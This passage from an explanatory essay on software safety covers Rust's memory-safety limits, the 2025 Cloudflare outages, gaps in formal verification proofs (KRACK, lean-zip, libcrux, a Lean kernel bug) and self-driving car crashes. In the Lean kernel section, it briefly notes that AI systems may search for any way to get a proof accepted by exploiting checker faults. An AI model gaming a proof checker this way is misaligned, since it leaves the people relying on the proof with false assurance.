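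About 4 percent of Android's Rust, an estimated 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as faulty as C or C++, they would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities, but Google had found only one. Vander Stoep isn't certain why unsafe Rust has so few vulnerabilities, but suggests it may be because programmers keep unsafe blocks small and review them closely, and because most of Rust's checks still apply inside them.

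However, the safety of an unsafe block depends on the programmer's reasoning. In December 2025 the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, received its first CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws) for Rust code. The code was in a rewrite of Binder, which passes messages between Android programs. According to Debian's *CVE-2025-68260*, the programmer had justified an unsafe operation in a comment, on the grounds that an item would always be either in one particular list or in no list. In fact it could be in a different list, which another task might be changing at the same time. This corrupted memory and could cause a crash.

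Memory-safe languages don't protect code that is still in C++. Google's November 2026 update for Android fixed 216 flaws, and according to Cybernews' *Google patches massive Android flaw* (2026), the worst was a buffer overflow in C++ code that makes preview images. The overflow, in a file with a 2017 copyright notice, could have let an attacker run programs on a phone without the owner tapping anything.

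### How much of the total risk disappears

A memory-safe language removes nearly all memory faults in the code it covers, including those nobody has found. In the risk formula, it therefore reduces U, the unlisted risk, as well as deleting one of the listed terms. It does the same for code that programmers have yet to write.

The total number of vulnerabilities still falls by much less than the number of memory faults. Suppose a product has 1,000 vulnerabilities, 700 of them memory faults, and its makers rewrite it in a language that cuts memory faults a thousandfold and changes nothing else. The product then has 0.7 memory faults on average and 300 others, so the total has fallen by a factor of about 3.3. If memory faults had been only 20 percent of the total, it would have fallen by a factor of 1.25. Counting vulnerabilities understates the benefit, because attackers can do more with memory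 faults than with most others. But applying "a thousand times safer" to the whole product would repeat the Yakima staff's mistake about AECL's five orders of magnitude. Vander Stoep's own claim correctly covers only the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities.

The example also assumes that N in the formula is zero, meaning that a rewrite brings no new faults. N appears to be low at Google, where developers undo medium and large changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as similar changes in C++. This suggests that the Rust code has fewer faults of other kinds as well. Vander Stoep compared only Google developers, many of whom write both languages, but teams may have chosen Rust for different kinds of work.

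Canonical, which publishes the popular Linux version Ubuntu, replaced a set of Ubuntu's basic file-handling commands, long written in C, with a Rust version called uutils, and paid for a security audit. The first round produced 73 findings, seven of them critical (quoted in Coopersmith, 2026), and a second round found 40 more. Canonical registered 44 of the problems as CVEs, none of which concerned memory safety, according to *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* (Mitchell, 2026).

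Many of them concerned how the program interacts with the rest of the computer. Suppose a command running with an administrator's rights checks that a path leads to a harmless temporary file, then opens that path to write to it. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to the system's password file, and the command overwrites the passwords. Every access to memory is correct, so Rust's memory-safety checks do not prevent the attack. Funk (2026) reports in *uutils coreutils CVEs* that Canonical kept the old C versions of the commands for copying, moving and deleting files in Ubuntu 26.04 because of races like this. Canonical's *An update on rust-coreutils* calls the migration a success overall, and developers have since repaired most of the problems.

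### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and filtering out attacks. Every request passes through a program called a proxy. In November 2025, the company was moving its customers from an older proxy to a new one written in Rust. On November 18, visitors to many sites began to see error pages. Cloudflare restored most traffic after about three hours. Its chief executive called it the company's worst outage since 2019 (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

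The trouble began in Bot Management, a product that uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a person or an automated program sent each request. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it takes into account. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it to every machine in its network. That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The change gave the query that produced the file access to a second set of tables, so it returned many features more than once.

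The model was using about 60 features. To save time, the proxy reserved memory for them in advance, with a limit of 200, but the new file contained more. In a carelessly written C program, the extra features might have overwritten adjacent memory. The Rust proxy correctly checked the number against the limit and reported an error.

Rust makes it hard to overlook such an error. A function that can fail returns either a result or an error, and the calling code has to handle both before it can use the result. The quickest way is to call `unwrap()`, which extracts the result or panics if there is none. Cloudflare's code called `unwrap()`, so the proxy panicked and visitors got error pages. debugndiscover's *An FP Practitioner's Perspective on the Cloudflare Feature-File Outage* points out that a programmer can reasonably use `unwrap()` for facts about the program itself, such as that a list written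 two lines earlier contains a certain number. Cloudflare's code used it for an assumption about the outside world, that no file from the database would ever be too long.

The older proxy received the same file. It kept running, but it could no longer calculate scores and gave every request a zero. Cloudflare's scores run from 1, for a request that almost certainly came from a bot, to 99, for one almost certainly from a person. Cloudflare's *Bot scores* lists zero as "Not computed", and the company warns in its documentation that a zero does not mean a request is safe or human. But a customer's rule that blocks every request with a score below 30 will also block zeros. Prince writes that customers with rules against bots would have seen many false positives, where the rules blocked real people. Like the zero from `safe_div`, this zero meant that no value had been calculated, but other parts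 of the system treated it as a real result.

### Which proxy was safer

For a site that didn't use bot scores, the older proxy was safer because visitors noticed nothing, whereas the same site behind the new proxy could be unreachable. During the outage, Cloudflare moved two of its own services back to an earlier version of the proxy. That version had the same problem, but Prince writes that the impact was smaller.

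A shop that blocked visitors with low bot scores lost its customers on either proxy. On the new one, customers saw an error page, and the owner could tell that something had broken. On the older one, the shop turned customers away as bots, and its logs might have looked like a successful defence against an attack. The owner might have taken longer to notice the problem or blamed the wrong thing.

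If a site's owner had read the documentation and blocked only scores from 1 to 29, the older proxy would have let every bot through. That would hardly matter to a newspaper, but a bank that uses the scores to stop programs from guessing its customers' passwords might prefer to be offline for three hours. Neither proxy was safer for everyone, and memory safety doesn't help to choose between them, because nothing suggests that either one accessed memory it shouldn't have.

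### The outage of 5 December

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare's older proxy caused another outage. Cloudflare (2025) reports that it lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28 percent of the web traffic the company serves.

After researchers disclosed a critical vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites, Cloudflare wanted to inspect larger requests for attempts to exploit it, but an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. The engineers didn't need the tool then, so they turned it off with a killswitch, which quickly disables a misbehaving rule. They had used the killswitch many times, but never on a rule of the type "execute", which runs another set of rules. The proxy correctly skipped the rule, but then tried to record the results of the rules it had not run. This made it look for an object that didn't exist, and it answered requests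 with error pages.

This code was written in Lua, a language that also protects programs from ordinary memory errors, and the fault had been there for years. Cloudflare states that a language with a strong type system, which checks what kind of value each piece of code can receive, prevents this sort of mistake, and the error did not occur in the Rust proxy in December. In November, however, the Rust proxy had failed completely while the older one kept running, so a customer who chose between them based on either outage alone would have picked the one that failed in the other. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) notes that the killswitch was itself meant to make the system more reliable, much as the piece of zirconium in the Fermi reactor was meant to make it safer.

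In the spring of 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the changes that would have prevented both outages. One is a rule against `unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts, which removes the pattern behind the November failure. The company also now sends most configuration changes to a small part of its network first, watches for problems, and automatically reverses the change if it finds any. This limits the harm from any bad configuration, as long as the harm shows up in what Cloudflare measures. Monitoring only for error pages would have missed the older proxy's zeros.

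Cloudflare also went through its products and decided how each should fail. If a new Bot Management file is unreadable, the proxy will keep using the old one. If there is no old one, it will let traffic through, which the company considers much better than downtime. Letting traffic through suits the newspaper better than the bank. In December, Cloudflare had said that some services would probably let customers choose whether to let traffic through or block it when a component fails. A compiler cannot make that choice, because nothing in the code shows whether a site would lose more by turning people away or by letting bots in.

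## Formally verified software: safe according to a specification

A memory-safe language guarantees the same few properties for every program written in it, while formal verification can guarantee much more, but only for one program at a time. Developers write a specification in mathematical language and prove that the program meets it for every possible input. A tool called a proof assistant checks each step of the proof. Testing every pair of inputs to a routine that adds two 64-bit numbers would take $2^{128}$ runs, which no computer could finish, but a proof can cover all of them in a few lines.

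What such a proof establishes has the form

$$E \wedge T \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the program meets } S$$

where S is the specification. E is the assumption that the environment, such as a network or a hard disk, behaves as the proof's model of it does. T is the assumption that the tools work, including the proof assistant, the compiler and the runtime, which is the supporting code that handles memory and files while a program runs. This is a relative safety claim, but an unusually strong one, because it excludes every departure from S without anybody having to list them. Whether meeting S makes the program safe to use is a separate question, and the proof assistant cannot answer it.

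### A specification for sorting

Suppose someone specifies a sorting program by requiring its output to be in ascending order. For an output $y_1, \dots, y_n$, this means

$$y_i \le y_j \quad \text{whenever } i < j$$

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. A proof assistant would accept a proof of this, even though the program would lose all of its users' data.

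Given the list 3, 1, 3, a better specification might require a sorted output of the same length, but 0, 0, 0 would pass. It might also require the output to contain the same values, but 1, 1, 3 would still pass. To make 1, 3, 3 the only correct answer, the specification must require each value to appear exactly as often as in the input.

Even the improved specification may not suit the job. If a hospital sorts its waiting patients by urgency, patients of equal urgency should keep their order of arrival. The specification allows a program to put the newest of them first every time, so someone with a broken wrist could wait all day. It also sets no limit on how long the program may run. These gaps are easy to find because everybody knows what a sorted list looks like, but a gap in the specification of a complicated protocol can go unnoticed for years.

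### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2 is a protocol that encrypts traffic between Wi-Fi access points and the devices that connect to them. He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005), in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, gave a formal proof of the standard behind it, with a separate proof for each part. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could nevertheless decrypt traffic without knowing the password. They called their method a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK. It exploits the four-message "handshake" with which a device joins a network:

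1. The access point and the device start from a shared secret, which on a home network comes from the Wi-Fi password. In the first two messages they exchange random numbers, and each side computes a fresh session key from these numbers and the secret.
2. The access point sends message 3. The device installs the key, meaning that it starts to encrypt with it, and sets a packet counter to its initial value. It confirms with message 4.
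3. The device encrypts each packet with the key and the next value of the counter, so that no two packets use the same combination.
4. An attacker who relays messages between the two holds back message 4. The access point concludes that message 3 got lost and sends it again.
5. The device installs the same key a second time, which resets the counter. Its next packets reuse combinations it has already used.

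The reuse matters because WPA2 encrypts a message m by combining it, bit by bit, with a stream of bits k that depends only on the key and the counter. If two packets share the same k, then

$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = (m_1 \oplus k) \oplus (m_2 \oplus k) = m_1 \oplus m_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the encrypted packets and ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The stream k has dropped out. An attacker who can guess one message, perhaps because it is a routine network request, can work out the other.

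The attack does not contradict the proof. Vanhoef's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* explains that the proof established that the session key stays private and that each side is who it claims to be. Both remain true during the attack. But the proof did not model when a device should install the key, so it could not rule out installing the key twice. Other researchers had proved that the encryption was secure as long as no counter value repeated under the same key. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* blames the fact that apparently nobody had looked closely at the handshake and the encryption together. The encryption proof relied on an assumption that the handshake proof did not guarantee, much as the Mars Polar Lander's software relied on touchdown signals that its legs could also produce in mid-air.

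*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identifies three simplifications in the 2005 work, each of which was enough to hide the attack. The 2005 work left out the properties of the encryption, modelled only one of the protocol's counters, and omitted the loop in the handshake that lets a device receive message 3 again. The paper describes the 2005 proofs as sketches, so a computer had probably not checked them. Checking them would not have revealed the attack, because the reasoning appears to have been sound and the omissions were in the model.

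Windows and iOS violated the standard by not accepting a repeated message 3. This protected them from this version of the attack and left them less vulnerable than devices that followed the standard more closely, although a related attack on the key for broadcast messages still worked against them.

### Proving that a repair works

The first repairs to WPA2 rested on informal arguments. Vanhoef and Piessens suggested countermeasures, and IEEE, which maintains the standard, adopted a slightly different one. A year later, in *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) bypassed IEEE's countermeasure. They let a device install a new broadcast key, then used messages from a power-saving mode to make it reinstall the old one. They concluded that preventing key reinstallation was harder than expected and called for a formal model of the standard.

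Cremers and colleagues built a formal model of WPA2 that covers the handshake, the distribution of broadcast keys, the power-saving mode, the encryption and the way these interact. They also made the attacker stronger than a real one by assuming that a single repeated counter value reveals the whole key, when in practice it usually allows only limited damage. When they left out the countermeasures, the KRACK attacks appeared in the model, which is good evidence that it was detailed enough.

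They then added two countermeasures that Vanhoef and Piessens had proposed. A device must not reset the counter of a key it is already using, and it must delete the broadcast key before it goes to sleep. They proved that, with both in place, the keys stay secret and the two sides of a handshake agree on whom they are talking to and which key they share. The proof has about 70 intermediate theorems, and a computer checked nearly all of them in around two hours, with some human guidance on three.

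Cremers and colleagues state the limits of their result. They did not prove that a device can never reinstall a broadcast key, and reinstalling one might let an attacker replay old broadcasts. An attacker can still try to guess a weak password offline. The proof also covers only the design, not the products that implement it. In a flaw known as Kr00k, some Wi-Fi chips kept encrypting and sending data after a device had disconnected, which the standard does not allow.

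### lean-zip

Proofs about a protocol's design leave room for mistakes in the code, but developers can also prove theorems about the code itself. In 2026 ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. They also wrote the proofs. One of the main theorems about the result, lean-zip, is

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(x, \ell)) = x$$

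for every piece of data x smaller than 1 gigabyte and every compression level ℓ. Compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original.

This theorem alone has a gap like the one in the sorting specification. It would hold even if both functions returned their input unchanged and so never made a file smaller. lean-zip also has proofs about the compression method, so it avoids this particular problem.

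The theorem also covers decompression only for data that lean-zip's own compressor produced. A file that arrives by email may be damaged or built by an attacker, so it may not be the compressed form of anything. The theorem would still hold if the decompressor responded to such a file by reporting an error, returning nonsense or trying to use all of the computer's memory. This case matters most for security because attackers can choose which files to send.

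kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip with malformed files. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, so as not to discourage anyone by revealing that the code was verified, and gave the rest to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed a target huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. It also wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on past attacks on zlib. In about 19 hours the fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times.

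They found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but they did lead to two other faults. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, and it calculated this sum in a 64-bit number, which returns to 0 after $2^{64} - 1$. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes could claim to contain $2^{64} - 1$ bytes of compressed data. The runtime then reserved

$$(24 + 2^{64} - 1) \bmod 2^{64} = 23$$

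bytes and allowed the program to read far more than that into them. The Therac-25's one-byte counter failed through the same arithmetic. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 released up to then.

The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads archives, which nobody had proved anything about. It tried to allocate as much memory as the size listed in a file, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes crashed the program. The `unzip` program first compares the listed size with the real one. The same check in lean-zip would also have stopped the malicious archive from reaching the runtime's fault, though other Lean programs would still have been exposed to it.

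Neither fault contradicts any theorem, because both were outside what the proofs covered, and 105 million fuzzing attempts found no faults in what they did cover. kirancodes.me calls that the remarkable result and compares it with a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which testers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified stages. However, the lean-zip test is weaker evidence for the theorems than it appears, because the fuzzers looked mainly for crashes and memory faults. Lean is a memory-safe language, so lean-zip's code would probably have had few memory faults even without proofs.

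The objection also doesn't help someone whose computer has just run out of memory, because they used the whole program to open an archive, including the parser and the runtime, and only some of it was verified.

### "Verification Theatre"

Cryspen, a cryptographic software company, publishes a library called libcrux. It includes code for ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. In *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (2024), Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues described how they proved that this code never panics and computes the right results. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), Cryspen advertised libcrux as offering "the highest level of assurance".

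In *Verification Theatre* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, a firm that sells security audits, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in code that nobody had verified. One of these had caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another, hpke-rs numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter that silently returned to 0 after about 4.3 billion messages, so the encryption reused earlier values. The KRACK attack forces Wi-Fi devices into the same kind of reuse.

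The other four were in the specifications and proofs themselves. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which uses the name CE Labs for Cryspen, explains three of them. ML-KEM shortens certain numbers to d bits and later expands them again, by multiplying by 3,329, dividing by $2^d$ and rounding. To round a division by N to the nearest whole number, a program can add N/2 first and then drop the remainder. The correct formula for expanding y is therefore

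$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead of $2^{d-1}$. The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down, and belongs in the formula for shortening, which divides by 3,329. With d = 1 and y = 0, the correct answer is 0, but the specification gave 832.

The program itself used the correct formula, so it did not meet its specification, and trying to prove that it did would have exposed the mistake. Nobody noticed because the developers had set their tools to "admit" the relevant proof, or accept it without checking. Another specification left out a step of the encryption that the program correctly performed, and the tools admitted that proof too. The third fault was a lemma, a minor theorem used to prove others, that falsely stated that certain 12-bit numbers (up to 4,095) fit into a single bit. By default the tools skipped the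 lemma because it was slow to check, yet Cryspen's documentation listed that part of the code as fully verified.

Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reports the fourth, a wrong specification in the digital signature code. This specification undermined the proofs for a version of that code using special processor instructions.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to the early findings in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He writes that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that libcrux is still a pre-release library and that users should ask whether it is mature enough for their purposes. He acknowledges bugs in unverified parts but states that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software answered that statement the same day by publishing its first three findings of faults in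 the specifications and proofs.

The sentence may still be literally true of the code, since in the first two cases the code was right and the specification was wrong. "Vulnerability" is a strong word for an error that never made a program misbehave. But a customer who pays for verified code is also paying for the evidence, and some of that evidence did not exist. Bhargavan also writes that Cryspen's automated checks must reverify all the code before the company accepts any change. Symbolic Software found no setting in the project that turned on the slow proofs. Both accounts could be accurate, because a check that admits a proof, accepting it without verifying it, also reports success.

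The two sides also criticized each other's conduct. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen closed its proposed fixes, blocked it and then applied the fixes without credit. Cryspen called Symbolic Software's disclosure of the faults irresponsible. GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf* (2026) includes a February 13 notice in which Cryspen urges users of hpke-rs to upgrade. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

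Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure at the boundary between verified and unverified code, so these failures can't all be attributed to one company's carelessness. The two projects differed in how well they documented that boundary and whether they ran their proofs automatically.

### A fault in the proof checker

Running every proof through a checker is only useful if the checker is sound. Lean relies on a program called the kernel, which checks each proof before Lean accepts it. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. The kernel accepted it, and Lean reported that it rested on no unproved assumptions. Three days later, according to Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), another user traced the "disproof" to a fault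 in the kernel. In certain definitions, the kernel failed to check that an expression referred to the right kind of data.

Brossard used the fault to prove that 0 = 1. This is much worse than one wrong theorem, because for any number x it gives

$$x = x \cdot 1 = x \cdot 0 = 0$$

All numbers are then equal, so somebody could prove that a drip set to 0 millilitres an hour is delivering 2. They could also prove any other statement, including that a program meets its specification.

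A second, independently written checker, Nanoda, also accepted the false disproof. Anyone who relies on two checkers assumes that they will fail independently, and AECL probably assumed the same of its microswitches.

The fault was very unlikely to arise by accident. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program inside Lean while it built the project, and engineer two expressions with the same hash, a short number that the kernel used to identify them. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, submitted a fix the day the fault was identified, and a test version with the fix appeared the next day. Brossard advises organisations that use Lean for critical work to recheck their existing proofs with the fixed kernel.

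Honest mathematicians were therefore at little risk. The risk is greater for people who accept proofs from strangers or from AI systems, which may search for any way to get a proof accepted. "This is going to keep happening," de Moura said, because AI systems are good at finding such faults.

### What a proof changes

Even with these gaps, a proof leaves far less for people to check. Bhargavan gives figures for HACL*, an older verified library that he helped develop and that Firefox and Linux use. Its tools generate about 135,000 lines of code from verified sources and add 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, and users more often found bugs in the connecting code. A reviewer can therefore focus on the specifications and roughly 1 percent of the code. The compilers and the proof assistant still need testing, but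 many other projects use them, so more people are likely to find their bugs.

In the risk formula, a proof removes all departures from the specification, including those nobody listed, as long as its assumptions hold. Much of the remaining risk lies in those assumptions and in the specification, and people can examine each separately. Someone who knows hospitals can read the sorting specification and ask about patients of equal urgency without reading any code. Cremers and colleagues list six assumptions in their model of WPA2. One is that a device sends messages in the order it queued them, which a manufacturer can test on its own products. The tester of lean-zip examined the runtime over a weekend.

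This works less well for an assumption that nobody has written down. The 2005 proof of WPA2 did not state that a device installs each key only once, so a reader would have had to compare the model with the standard and notice that a step was missing. But because the model was explicit, Cremers and colleagues could later show which simplifications had hidden the attack. Nobody could do that with AECL's unexplained estimate of how often the Therac-25 would select the wrong energy.

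## Self-driving cars: hazards that were not on the list

Nobody has specified good driving completely enough to prove that a car will do it. Developers can specify parts of the job, such as stopping at a red light, but a car may also encounter a loose mattress, a funeral procession or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. It has to respond to each of these somehow, so it can hurt people even when no part has broken and the software does exactly what its programmers intended.

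A low sun can dazzle a camera that works perfectly. If the software then misses a white lorry against a bright sky, a mechanic who takes the car apart afterwards will find nothing to repair.

### Four kinds of situation

The car industry's older safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, covers parts that fail, while its companion, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a failure. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines its goal as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These can be in the specification, for example if nobody decided what the car should do at a funeral procession, or in performance, for example if a camera is dazzled. According to the Swedish edition, SIS's *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten*, the standard covers foreseeable misuse and bad advice from a remote operator, but not cyberattacks.

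The standard sorts situations into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a pedestrian on a crosswalk, for whom the car reliably stops | Area 2: a low sun, which the developers know can dazzle the camera |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a situation nobody thought of, which the car happens to handle well | Area 3: a situation nobody thought of, which the car handles dangerously |

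Developers must shrink Areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is reasonable. In the risk formula, Area 2 corresponds to the listed terms and Area 3 to part of U, the unlisted risk. Discovering a hazardous situation moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, but the car is no safer until somebody fixes the problem.

Nobody can write a test for a situation they haven't thought of, but developers can arrange to run into some. They can drive on public roads with a trained person at the wheel, vary simulated traffic at random, and keep recording surprises after the cars go into service. The record also gives some idea of how much is still missing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a formula for this while breaking codes in the Second World War. If developers have logged n surprises and sorted them into types, and $n_1$ of those types have turned up exactly once, then

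$$P(\text{the next surprise is of a new type}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

Suppose a fleet has logged 2,000 surprises, and 100 types of surprise have occurred only once. About 5 percent of further surprises will be of a type the developers have never seen. If the log grows to 10,000 surprises and still has 100 such types, the figure falls to about 1 percent.

The estimate holds only for the same roads, weather and software, and it doesn't show how much harm a new type of hazard would do. It also depends on someone noticing each new hazard, and a car that fails to detect an object at all may log nothing.

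### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone for them, reconstructed the last seconds. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away, at a speed of 44 mph:

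- **5.6 seconds before impact:** radar detected an object, and the software classified it as a vehicle.
- **5.2 seconds:** lidar, which measures distance with laser light, also detected it. The software changed the classification to "other" and treated the object as stationary.
- **4.2 to 2.7 seconds:** the classification alternated between "vehicle" and "other". The predicted path alternated between standing still and driving along the next lane.
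- **2.6 seconds:** the software classified the object as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would ride along the next lane.
- **1.5 seconds:** the classification returned to "other". The object was now partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around it.
- **1.2 seconds:** the classification changed to "bicycle" again, this time fully in the car's path. There was no longer room to steer around it.

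The software could have predicted the woman's path by simple subtraction. An object at position $x_1$ at time $t_1$ and at $x_2$ at time $t_2$ has the velocity

$$v = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{t_2 - t_1}$$

Predicting an object's path from its movement takes two positions, and the software discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to use her history, it also assumed that she was following a lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It could have predicted a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object that it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

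Uber's engineers had also worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for nothing. So they made the software wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking, to give it time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over. It would then brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow gently. The engineers had limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the maximum of 7 would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the 1.2 seconds available. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

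Two other protections were missing. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensors. With its braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The operator was supposed to watch the road but was streaming a video on her phone, and Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car about five months before the crash. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

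This hazard may not have belonged in Area 3. Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies that stepped into the road away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The training department anticipated jaywalking, but the software could not predict it for an object it had not recognised as a person.

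### San Francisco, October 2023

In Tempe the software reacted too little and too late. On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, seriously injured a woman by carrying out a safety measure. A human driver in the next lane hit her first and threw her into the robotaxi's path. According to Cruise's recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, the robotaxi steered right and braked hard but still hit her. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet by Cruise's account. She survived.

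Pulling over after a minor crash is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The manoeuvre was dangerous here only because a woman was under the car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent, an engineering consultancy, found that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position.

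*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that the software had lost track of the pedestrian after the first driver hit her, and that it did not detect that the car was dragging her, although her legs were partly visible to one camera. It also suggests the much simpler precaution of keeping the car still after a crash with a pedestrian until a remote human confirms that it may move. This precaution would not depend on correcting any of the three errors.

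After a pedestrian crash, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave following a collision. According to NHTSA, the defect could occur when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports the company's estimate that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen about once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 5 million miles in testing would have a 5 to 39 percent chance of having at least one such crash.

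### Waymo and the school buses

The next failure was much easier to foresee. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children on an undivided road, and every learner has to know the rule. Yet some cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past. Cameras on school buses in Austin recorded 19 violations in the autumn of 2025.

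Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on all affected cars by November 17. On December 10 it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles to cover the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient and refused the Austin schools' request to keep its cars off the road at school times.

The violations continued. Austin recorded one on December 1 (CBT News, *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*), and by late January there had been at least four since the update (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The Austin district's total had reached 23, and Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

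The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later cases, on January 12. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. A remote human had approved the move, as the Cruise paper recommended after a crash, but was wrong. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it released this preliminary account in March 2026.

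On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The regulator has not published how many. A recall query is not a finding against the company, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

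The fix may have helped considerably, even though most of the incidents came after it. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* states that the recall covered software released from August 20, 2025, about three months before the fix was complete. If NHTSA's count ran until it opened the query, it covered nearly a year after the fix, with roughly three times as many school days as the period before it. At an unchanged rate, about three-quarters of the incidents would have come after the fix. If only 51 percent did, the daily rate fell by about two-thirds, and the rate per vehicle fell further if the fleet grew. Waymo's statement that performance had "meaningfully improved", quoted in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026), may therefore be true, but its earlier statement that the fix was sufficient was false.

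Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also said that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the engineer Philip Koopman estimates that they commit violations roughly ten times as often. As a crude check, we can use Peña's statement that human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 violations a year before the school district reduced the number. Waymo's cars committed 23 in a little over half a school year, or about 40 in a full one, which is 0.4 percent of the human total. Waymo therefore did better than human drivers only if its cars made up more than 0.4 percent of the traffic that met stopped buses. That would be a large share for a fleet of about 3,000 cars spread over several cities, so Koopman is probably right that Waymo did worse, though perhaps not ten times worse.

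### Crash rates

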